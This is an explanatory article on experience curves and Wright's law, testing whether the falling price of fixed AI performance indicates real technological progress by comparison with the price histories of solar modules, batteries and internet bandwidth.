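# Falling AI prices and experience curves as evidence of real technological progress

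## What are experience curves, and why are they used to tell progress from mania?

An experience curve describes how the cost of making a product falls as its makers gain practice. In the standard form, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units made so far) doubles. Engineers noticed the pattern in aircraft factories between the world wars, and researchers later fitted it to ships, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. Planners mostly use it to forecast costs.

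Experience curves are also used in arguments about technology booms. During a boom, investors pay more and more for companies, but share prices alone can't show whether the companies' products are getting better or cheaper to make. A long, steady fall in unit cost looks like stronger evidence of progress, because investors' enthusiasm alone doesn't reduce the hours needed to build an aeroplane. Since 2024, people in the AI industry have made roughly this argument about the falling price of AI.

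### Wright's law and its rival

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the finding in 1936. He had begun studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that the idea was prominent in military procurement at least a decade before Wright's paper.

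Wright had little data. One of his series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. On ordinary graph paper his curves dropped steeply and then flattened, but on logarithmic paper, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, they became straight lines. Wright attributed the decline to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes interrupting them, machine setup time being spread over more aircraft, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. He assumed that nobody made major changes to the design.

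A straight line on logarithmic paper corresponds to the equation

C = aX^(-b)

where C is unit cost, X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets the steepness of the fall. Doubling X multiplies C by 2^(-b), wherever on the curve one starts. The learning rate, meaning the percentage by which unit cost falls per doubling, is therefore 1 - 2^(-b). If b is one third, each doubling leaves about 80% of the previous cost, which explains why RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* can offer "Minus One-third Curve" and "Eighty Per Cent Curve" as names for the same thing.

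If the learning rate is 20% and the first unit costs 100, the second unit costs 80, the fourth 64 and the thirty-second about 33. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, the cost is 100 × 0.8^10, or about 11. Each doubling takes twice as many extra units as the last, from one for the first doubling to 512 for the tenth. So a product that already exists in the millions will get cheaper only slowly, unless its market is still growing fast.

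C can measure either the average cost of all units built so far or the cost of the latest one. Wright's own curve used the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page from the cost guide of the US Congress's audit office, gives an example: if the first 10 units cost $100 on average and the average falls by 10% with each doubling of output, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Later analysts also applied the percentage to the cost of the latest unit. The choice hardly affects the learning rate. If the average follows aX^(-b), then X units cost aX^(1-b) in total, and one more unit costs about (1-b)aX^(-b). The latest unit therefore costs less than the average, but beyond the first few units both fall by almost the same percentage with each doubling.

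The rival description is an exponential trend in time, or generalised Moore's law, in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. (Moore's law proper is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Both patterns can hold at once, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains, provided cumulative production grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years, a learning rate of 20% lowers unit cost by 20% every two years, or a bit under 11% a year, and the same data form a straight line on either chart. Industries often grow this smoothly, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two laws then give similar forecasts. But "ten times cheaper every year" only describes how cost changes over time, so calling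 it an experience curve requires production figures as well.

### Unit cost, price and asset price

People easily confuse what a product costs to make, what it sells for, and what investors pay for the company that makes it. The B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War, is a good example for distinguishing them because the air force later studied its production in detail.

The five B-17s that Boeing's main Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fitted Wright's formula to the monthly record and found that labour hours per plane fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. Labour is a large part of unit cost, which also includes materials and overhead.

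The US government paid Boeing $242,200 for the first B-17E, the earliest version that Boeing built in large numbers, and $144,824 for the last B-17G. The price fell by 40%, while labour hours fell by 89%.

The markup is price divided by unit cost, so a seller with a markup below one loses money on every unit. A lower price can come from a lower unit cost or a lower markup, and the buyer cannot tell which from the bill. Even with no change in unit cost, Boeing could have given the government the same 40% price cut by lowering its markup from 1.5 to 0.9. Labour records for the B-17 show that something in the factory did change, but for most products outsiders have only the prices.

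Boeing's shares also had a price. This was an asset price, which is what investors pay for shares, houses or other investments. It depended on what buyers thought Boeing would earn and what the next buyer would pay. A share price can double without any change in the factory. A mania is a period in which asset prices rise far above what later earnings justify because people buy expecting to sell at a higher price.

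### Why quality has to stay fixed

The bomber prices also understate progress because they don't account for improvements in the aircraft. The last B-17G was considerably better armed than the first B-17E, so the government's value for money improved by more than the 40% price fall suggests. This error is modest over three and a half years, but over a century or two it can make prices appear to rise when the price of the same quality has fallen.

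The classic demonstration is *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus tracked the price of a single service, lighting, through history in the mid-1990s. People buy firewood, candles, oil and bulbs to get light, which can be measured in lumen-hours. (A candle gives off about 13 lumens while it burns.) Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in front of a light meter, and then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts the results into working time. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood yield 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, the pay for sixty hours of work bought 52 years of light from that bulb.

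An ordinary price index misses nearly all of the fall in the price of light. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports two of Nordhaus's figures for the change between 1800 and 1992. The price of light rose three- to fivefold when measured by the prices of the things people bought to make light, as a statistician compiling GDP would measure it, but fell more than a hundredfold per lumen-hour. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate history of lighting in the United Kingdom, estimates that lighting services in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what they did in 1800, and that the average person used 6,500 times as much.

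The lumen-hour is an imperfect measure too, because it counts only light. A wood fire also warms the room and cooks dinner, and a tallow candle smells bad. Holding quality constant means choosing one thing to measure and ignoring the rest, which is tolerable only as long as the rest matters little to the buyer.

### The same tools applied to AI

The AI products in question are mostly language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write text. A developer first trains a model, at great expense and before making any sales from it, and then runs it for customers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Sellers bill for inference by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long, and usually quote a price per million tokens.

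The price of a token, like the price of a candle, doesn't reflect how good the output is. Analysts therefore score models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A well-known older one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Analysts pick a score and find the lowest price each month among the available models that reach it. This gives the price of fixed performance. Often the cheapest seller offers an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, so many companies can host the same model and undercut each other.

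The two ways of measuring differ as much here as they did for light. In November 2024, OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same price per million as GPT-3 at its launch. By that comparison, prices had not fallen in three years. But Guido Appenzeller found in *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024) that a small open-weight model could by then match GPT-3's MMLU score of 42 for six cents per million tokens.

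These series track the cheapest offer on the market for a fixed level of performance, regardless of how many customers buy it. The long British series of lighting prices in Our World in Data's *Light at Night* instead weights candles, whale oil and gas by how much of each people used.

### The argument from falling prices

Set out in steps, the argument under test is short:

1. Manias raise asset prices without making anything cheaper to produce.
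2. AI at a fixed level of performance is getting cheaper fast.
3. So the AI boom has real progress behind it.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It would be true even if investors were paying far too much for AI companies, because a technology can improve quickly while its shares are a bad buy. The first premise is about unit cost, but the evidence for the second is about prices, so the argument works only if most of the fall in price comes from lower unit costs rather than a shrinking markup.

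Two well-known statements come close to this argument, though nobody prominent seems to have put it in exactly this form. Appenzeller, whom The Stack's *GenAI costs follow a Moore's Law-style curve, VC claims* identifies as an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his on 12 November 2024. He argued that a rapid decline in the cost of some underlying commodity largely drives technology cycles. In his account, that commodity was computing power in the PC revolution and network bandwidth in the dotcom boom, and the price of fixed AI performance was falling faster than either, about tenfold a year. He expected AI to go on yielding major advances "for quite a while" as a result. Appenzeller writes of "cost" throughout, but he collected list prices. He also says that competition among the hosts of open models cut profit margins, so by his own account part of the decline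 was in markup rather than cost.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in the essay *Three Observations* in February 2025. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a twofold gain every 18 months under Moore's law. His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but a tenfold fall each year compounds to only about 30-fold over 18 months. The example also compares the token prices of two different models, not the price of reaching one fixed score. The essay then says that OpenAI sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Altman bases this on a separate claim, that the economic value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself, but the falling price comes just before that claim and supports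 it. Fortune (2025) reports that by July 2025 he was saying the industry looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter".

Both men have a stake in the conclusion. Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by investing in technology companies, and Appenzeller's post ends by telling founders that the firm is keen to work with them. Altman's company sells inference and needs investors to keep funding its expansion. This is a reason to check their figures, not to dismiss them, and anyone can check Appenzeller's because he took them from public price lists. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a later academic paper, reports a similar result, with prices falling around five- to tenfold a year. Their stake matters more when they draw their conclusion from the figures, and there are three main reasons to doubt that inference.

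- Benchmarks may mislead, because a cheap model can match an old test score, sometimes after training on the test's own questions, without being as good at useful work.
- Prices may be subsidised, in which case buyers pay less while unit costs stay where they were and investors cover the difference.
- Real technologies have had manias too, and bandwidth, Appenzeller's own comparison, was getting cheaper during a boom that ended in a crash.

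## What did the price records of solar panels, batteries and bandwidth look like?

Appenzeller and Altman both estimate that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. On average, solar modules have taken about 17 years to become ten times cheaper, battery packs 14 to 15 years, and internet bandwidth about five.

| Product | Unit | Early price | Recent price | Average fall per year | Learning rate |
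|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | one watt of peak output | $106 in 1976 | just over €0.10 in 2026 | about 13% | 20–26% |
| Lithium-ion cells | one kilowatt-hour of storage | 100 in 1991 (index) | about 3 in 2018 (index) | 13% | 14–30% |
| Lithium-ion packs | one kilowatt-hour of storage | $1,474 in 2010 | $117 in 2026 | about 15% | no separate figure |
| Internet transit | one megabit per second for a month | $1,200 in 1998 | $5 in 2010 | about 37% | no agreed figure |

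### Solar modules

Sellers price solar modules, the framed panels mounted on roofs, per watt of peak output, which is the power they produce in strong, standardised sunlight. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the price at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. In the first half of 2026, modules in Europe cost just over €0.10 per watt, according to PV Tech's *European solar module prices tick above €0.1/Wp as buyer optimism remains high*. Modules are now roughly a thousand times cheaper per watt than they were fifty years ago.

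No single survey covers the whole half-century, so Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins two academic compilations, which run to 2009, to later figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) for modules sold in Europe. Combining sources this way might distort the trend slightly, but it can't account for a thousandfold fall in price.

Estimates of the learning rate range from about 20%, the figure Our World in Data uses, to 26%, the figure in the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that the roadmap's estimate, which covers 1976 to 2025, is up from 24.9% two editions earlier. Some of that increase may not reflect real learning, because a learning rate fitted to prices also includes the effect of shrinking markups. Two more years of data barely move a curve fitted to half a century unless the new prices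 are far below it, and they probably were because manufacturers had built too many factories. IEA PVPS (2025), the solar programme of the International Energy Agency, describes extreme overcapacity from 2023 and prices so low that they threatened manufacturers in every region.

The solar industry has also become so large that cumulative shipments take years to double. Manufacturers have shipped over 3 terawatts of modules in total, according to The smarter E's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaic (ITRPV) 2026 Launch* (2026). They shipped 706 gigawatts of that in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. At that pace, the next doubling will take more than four years.

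### Why solar modules got cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses manufacturing costs instead of prices. A module cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. The cost per watt fell 27-fold in 32 years, or about 10% a year.

Their model of the cost per watt amounts to

C = (S + M + P) / (W × y)

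where S is the cost of the silicon in a module, M the cost of its other materials (such as glass and aluminium), P the cost of labour, electricity and equipment, W the module's output in watts, and y the share of production that isn't faulty. More efficient cells raise W and so dilute all three costs at once. A bigger factory lowers only P, which in this model falls by about 17% per module each time the factory doubles in size.

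The total fall is hard to split between these causes because their effects multiply. Halving the silicon in a module saves a lot of money while silicon is expensive and much less after its price has dropped, so each cause's share would depend on which change came first in the calculation. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplied changes into added ones, and weighting each change by an average of the costs it affected.

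Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, is the simplest example. It rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. Silicon, other materials and plant costs averaged $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 per watt over the period, or about $12.30 together. (These are logarithmic means, which are lower than ordinary ones.) Multiplying $12.30 by 0.49 gives about $6, so efficiency accounts for 24% of the total fall of $24.99.

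The same calculation for every cause gives these shares of the fall in unit cost:

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per module | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
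| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | -5% | 4% | -4% |

The overall shares mostly describe the years before 2001, because costs fell by $25 per watt in that period and by only $3 afterwards. Costs still fell almost fourfold in the eleven years after 2001, and larger plants contributed most to that decline. A typical plant's annual capacity grew from 13 megawatts of modules in 2001 to 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

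These shares depend heavily on the model. For the first period, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the cost decline to plant size in an earlier analysis, compared with 8% for Kavlak and colleagues. The estimates differ partly because Nemet assumed that all costs fell as plants grew, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed that material costs did not. Efficiency was a major factor in both analyses.

Kavlak and colleagues then assign the changes to broader processes. They count a change as research and development (R&D) if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came gradually from routine manufacturing. They count savings from bigger plants and bulk buying as economies of scale. On this basis, R&D accounts for 59% of the fall between 1980 and 2012 and economies of scale for 22%. Learning by doing, which is what the "learning" in solar's "learning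 rate" would ordinarily mean, accounts for only 7%.

Kavlak and colleagues also attribute about 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market, a share that overlaps with their first breakdown. Governments supported solar power through schemes such as feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for the electricity, and the extra sales gave companies a reason to build large plants and pay for research. The 60% combines the contributions of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of all R&D, on the rough assumption that companies did about half of it. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would be roughly a third. The calculation depends on the assumption that higher sales led to the savings, which is hard to establish.

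The solar researcher Martin Green argues in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that this whole exercise overlooks a "butterfly effect" of people and events that happened to come together, without which solar would probably still be expensive. He may well be right about why the improvements happened when they did, but that doesn't put the improvements themselves in doubt. Wafers thinned from 500 to 180 micrometres, and the share of output without faults rose from 75% to 95%.

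### Lithium-ion batteries

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991. Their basic unit is the cell, and a pack combines cells, casing and electronics for use in a car. Buyers compare cells and packs by their price per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity.

Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, gathered 25 series of cell costs and prices and combined the most reliable ones. The inflation-adjusted price per kilowatt-hour fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. It fell by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. Nearly all of their data are prices, because battery makers seldom publish costs.

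Their learning rate for the same years is 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones, the oldest shape. Earlier studies had found rates from 14% to 30%. Much of that spread comes from seemingly minor choices, such as which years to include and how to measure production. Ziegler and Trancik fitted the curve to every stretch of seven or more years in their own data and got a wide range of rates from a single price series. If cumulative production is measured in number of cells, the rate for all cells is 20.4%, but if it is measured in the kilowatt-hours those cells can store, the rate is 18.9%. The second rate is lower because cells came to hold more energy, so total storage doubled more times than the number of cells did, and the same fall in price is spread over more doublings.

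Price per kilowatt-hour also leaves out a battery's size, which matters to phone and car makers. The best cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018, so a battery of the same capacity now takes up less than a third of the space. Ziegler and Trancik account for this by defining a cell's service as its energy capacity multiplied by its energy density. Price per unit of service fell 17% a year, instead of 13% for price per kilowatt-hour, and the learning rate is 27% instead of 20% for all cells and 31% instead of 24% for cylindrical ones.

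That adjustment treats doubling density as worth as much as doubling capacity. Ziegler and Trancik acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption, and they had no survey of buyers to use instead. It seems reasonable for a phone, where space is scarce, but it gives density far too much weight for a container of batteries beside a solar farm, where the plain price per kilowatt-hour is the better measure.

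The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked battery pack prices since 2010. McKerracher, its head of clean transport, charts a fall from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that the average rose 5% to $117 in 2026. That rise is measured from $111, the new survey's figure for 2025. It was the second annual increase in the series. Packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), an average decline of about 15% a year.

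To explain why battery costs fell, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the solar study's method to cylindrical cells in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. They compared cells from the late 1990s with cells from the early 2010s and estimated what each cost to make. About 38% of the fall in unit cost came from packing more electric charge into a cell of the same size. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) contributed 18%, and lower non-material costs 14%. Most of the fall came from R&D, mainly in chemistry and materials science, and a smaller part came from economies of scale. As Ziegler told MIT, research remained the biggest contributor even after the batteries were on the market.

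The study's data stop in 2015, before much of the growth in electric cars, and the causes of falling prices have probably changed since. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a move to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper cell chemistry. Packs of that type averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against $128 for packs based on nickel, manganese and cobalt, but they store less energy per litre. When buyers switch to them, the average price per kilowatt-hour falls partly because buyers are accepting a bulkier battery. A measure that leaves out density therefore now overstates progress for cars, although it understated it for decades.

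### Bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection can carry data. Its price fell much faster than that of solar modules or batteries, largely because engineers found ways to send far more data down glass fibres that were already in the ground.

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light. Early long-distance systems used one laser per fibre, so a company that ran out of capacity had to pulse the laser faster or use another fibre. Wavelength-division multiplexing lets many lasers share a fibre. Each laser emits a slightly different wavelength of infrared light. A device at one end combines the beams, and a device at the other end separates them, much as a prism separates colours. The beams barely interfere with each other, so sixteen wavelengths carry about sixteen times as much data as one.

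Distance was an obstacle because light fades as it travels through glass. Older systems restored the signal every few tens of kilometres by converting it into electricity and back into light. With sixteen wavelengths, every stop would have needed sixteen sets of this equipment. In the late 1980s researchers developed the erbium-doped fibre amplifier, a stretch of specially treated fibre that directly strengthens all the wavelengths of light in a band together, so one amplifier could replace a whole rack of electronics.

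By 1996 the American manufacturer Ciena was selling a system with 16 wavelengths, each carrying 2.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 40. By the early 2000s manufacturers offered 80 or more wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each, or at least 800 gigabits per second on a fibre that had carried 2.5 with a single laser. Operators could add this capacity without digging new trenches or laying new cable, which make up a large part of the cost of a long-distance line. However, the cost per bit falls only if customers use the new capacity, because idle wavelengths also cost money.

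The best-known price series for bandwidth covers internet transit, the service by which a network pays a larger one for access to the rest of the internet. William Norton, a consultant to network operators, compiled it largely from conversations with people in the trade. A megabit per second of transit cost about $1,200 a month in 1998 and $5 in 2010, a fall of about 37% a year. By the early 2020s, the research firm TeleGeography found offers below ten cents in the most competitive cities, though these were the lowest prices for very large orders and don't continue Norton's series exactly.

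Norton's figures are prices, which are a poor guide to unit cost in any particular year. Once a cable is in the ground, its owner is better off selling capacity at any price above the small cost of running it than leaving it unused. Prices can therefore fall well below the cost of rebuilding the network, as they did around the telecoms crash. The series also lacks production figures, and production has no obvious measure. It could be the data carried, the capacity installed, or capacity multiplied by distance. Bandwidth prices have a well-known yearly rate of decline but no generally accepted learning rate.

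### What the records have in common

For all their differences, the three records share four features.

1. They are long. Solar prices go back fifty years, battery prices 35, and transit prices more than two decades if one accepts the break in the series.
2. The unit is physical and barely changes. A watt, a kilowatt-hour and a megabit per second mean the same today as they did at the start, even though the products have improved in other ways.
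3. Many companies sell the product, so no single seller sets the price.
4. Engineers can identify what made the product cheaper, such as thinner wafers, denser cells or more wavelengths per fibre.

The length of the records is their most useful feature for telling falling unit costs from shrinking markups. If solar manufacturers had sold at three times unit cost in 1976 and sold at three quarters of it today, the change in markup would explain only a fourfold fall in price. Falling unit cost would have to explain the remaining factor of 250. Markups can shrink only so far before sellers go bankrupt, so a very large fall in price over several decades has to come mostly from unit cost.

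The bandwidth record is the weakest of the three here because its price data are informal and nobody has published a cost breakdown as detailed as those for solar modules and batteries. Competition stops sellers from keeping large markups for long, but it also leads to periods when everyone sells too cheaply.

None of the records is smooth over a year or two. Transit prices fell by about 16% between 1999 and 2000 and by about half between 2007 and 2008. A silicon shortage interrupted solar's progress in the mid-2000s. Module prices dropped sharply between 2022 and 2025 and then stayed roughly flat into early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. The fall in battery cell prices was interrupted around 1995 and 2008. Pack prices fell by 20% in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*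 (2025), and by 8% in 2025. They rose in 2026, though BloombergNEF had expected them to fall again that year.

One year's price may have little to do with technology, as the 2026 increase shows. Average pack prices rose by 16% in North America, where Kothari cites tariffs and more local production, and fell by 4% in Europe, where buyers had easier access to cheap Chinese batteries. Prices changed most for stationary storage packs, falling by 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, then rising by 23% in 2026 as demand soared. Some of that rise may reflect unit cost, since lithium was more than twice as expensive at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the IEA. Unit cost is less likely to explain the whole 45% fall, because battery metals were getting more expensive in 2025. Sellers probably also cut their markups, since the move to a cheaper chemistry seems unlikely to have lowered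 prices that much in one year by itself.

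## Does producing more make things cheaper, and do past curves predict future costs?

BloombergNEF expected battery packs to get cheaper in 2026, but they got more expensive. One wrong forecast for one product is weak evidence about cost curves in general. A proper test needs thousands of forecasts for many products, and the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer has worked with three teams that each ran such a test.

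Their results suggest that past trends predict future costs fairly well for products that are already getting cheaper. It is much harder to establish that making more of a product causes its cost to fall. This matters in a boom, when investors pay for a lot of extra production that may speed up progress or merely happen alongside it.

### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs or prices for 62 products, including transistors, aluminium and beer, along with the quantities produced. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They tested rival formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

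Nagy and colleagues started with six formulas. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and generalised Moore's law predicts it from the date. Goddard's formula uses only the number of units made in the current year, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The others were variations and combinations of these. One of them, which used both the date and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

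Wright's law produced the best forecasts, though only by a small margin. The products differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did. For every formula, the typical error was roughly

√E = 0.17 + 0.025T

where T is the number of years ahead and E is the error in the base-ten logarithm of cost. Ten years ahead, E is about 0.18, which means that the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Twenty years ahead, the factor is nearly 3.

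Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow under a very simple model. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line. To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and extend the average of the last n yearly changes. The expected squared error T years ahead is then

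K²(T + T²/n)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The T is there because new shocks keep accumulating. The T²/n is there because n years of noisy data give a slightly wrong trend, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every future year. Once a forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, the wrong trend becomes the bigger problem.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with T much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for these runs brought the formula into line with the errors at nearly every horizon, though this is slightly weaker support than it seems because they chose the size of the correction to match these same errors. Beyond about eleven years,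 costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast.

Enough time has passed to check their real forecast for solar modules. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and assumed that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, which gives roughly $0.22 in 2026. The European price in early 2026 was just over €0.10, or about $0.09 in 2013 dollars, so the forecast was about two and a half times too high. With the correction for runs, their formula gives a typical error of about that size over thirteen years. Some of the error probably reflects the recent glut of solar factories.

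### Why Wright's law fits so often

Wright's law and a plain time trend forecast about equally well, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

C = C₀e^(-mt)

X = X₀e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Putting that into the first gives

C = C₀(X/X₀)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. The derivation doesn't require production to affect cost. If a product's cost falls steadily for any reason while its sales grow steadily, its cost will follow an experience curve.

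In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, for example, the price of solar modules fell at a rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. The ratio of these rates is 0.38. Fitting Wright's law directly gives the same exponent, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23%. Nagy and colleagues made this comparison for their 62 products, and the two values nearly always agreed closely.

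The data for American milk measure performance instead of cost. Performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year. The fitted exponent is 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83% for each doubling of cumulative production. But production grew so slowly that a doubling would take about a century, and the data cover only 78 years. It seems much more likely that dairy farming improved for reasons unrelated to the total amount of milk ever produced.

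The same paper ran Wright's law against the time trend on 51 technologies. Wright's law had a large advantage in this test, because the researchers supplied the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. It still came out only slightly ahead. (The 51 technologies overlap heavily with those in the other two tests, so the three results aren't independent of one another.)

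Cumulative production grows very smoothly because it adds up the output of every past year, so one unusually good or bad year hardly changes the total. If output grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of output. On a logarithmic chart, cumulative production then rises in an almost straight line over time, so curve fitting cannot separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time. Separating them requires an industry whose output rises and falls sharply.

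The paper also cites work by Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved significantly while their makers still had little production experience. Production can't have been the main cause of those improvements.

### What prices and quantities can't separate

Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that demand makes it even harder to isolate the effect of learning on costs. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs raise production. A chart of cost against production therefore combines this effect with any learning.

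The argument takes only two equations. Let u be the rate at which cost would fall with no learning at all, thanks to progress elsewhere, such as better materials or computers. Let b be the true learning exponent. Then cost falls each year at the rate

m = u + bg

Now let d be the rate at which demand grows for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes, and let E be the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the markup is constant, price falls as fast as cost, and production grows at the rate

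g = d + Em

Solving the two equations together gives the exponent that an analyst would find by fitting Wright's law:

m/g = (u + bd)/(d + Eu)

An analyst who knows only prices and quantities can observe two values, m and g, but there are four unknowns, u, b, d and E. Any outside progress also makes the fitted exponent too high, as long as bE is below one.

The table works through two imaginary industries, with E equal to one in both.

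| | Industry without learning | Industry with only learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outside progress (u) | 4% a year | none |
| True learning exponent (b) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Demand growth from other causes (d) | 8% a year | 8% a year |
| Observed fall in cost (m) | 4% a year | 4% a year |
| Observed growth in production (g) | 12% a year | 12% a year |
| Fitted exponent (m/g) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fall in cost if a subsidy raises d to 16% | 4% a year | 8% a year |

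Both industries appear to have Wright's classic learning rate of about 20%, and their records of price and quantity are identical. They behave differently only when somebody intervenes. A subsidy that doubles d also doubles the rate at which cost falls in the industry with learning, but has no effect on cost in the other.

Nordhaus was mainly worried about economic models of climate policy, in which the choice between energy technologies depends partly on their learning rates. If those rates are too high, the models will be biased towards technologies that seem to have high learning rates, and will predict savings from early investment that never occur.

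The objection is less of a problem for the argument that falling AI prices are a sign of real progress, because that argument depends on unit costs falling, whether through learning or outside progress. But it does weaken the further claim that a boom pays for itself by pushing an industry down its experience curve.

### Evidence from wartime factories

One way around the problem is to study a case in which price had little effect on demand. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces bought weapons because they needed them at the front, so a fall in the price of a bomber did little to change how many they ordered. Production also rose sharply, levelled off and then dropped, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth trend over time.

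Economists had already studied parts of this record. The most famous case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship. American yards built about 2,700 of them, and the labour needed per ship fell sharply. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the improvement to learning from experience.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined the case using National Archives records on ship quality and the yards' investment in physical capital, such as buildings and machinery. Including capital in the calculation considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Part of the measured gain also came from lower ship quality.

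These findings show why labour hours can be a poor stand-in for unit cost. A new crane reduces the hours needed to build a ship, but the yard has to pay for the crane. And if later ships were worse than earlier ones, the cost of building a ship of the same quality fell by less than the cost per ship.

In a study of the B-17, Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause of the productivity gains, even though Wright's formula fitted the monthly labour record well. Productivity stopped improving when Boeing scaled production back, although experience was still accumulating.

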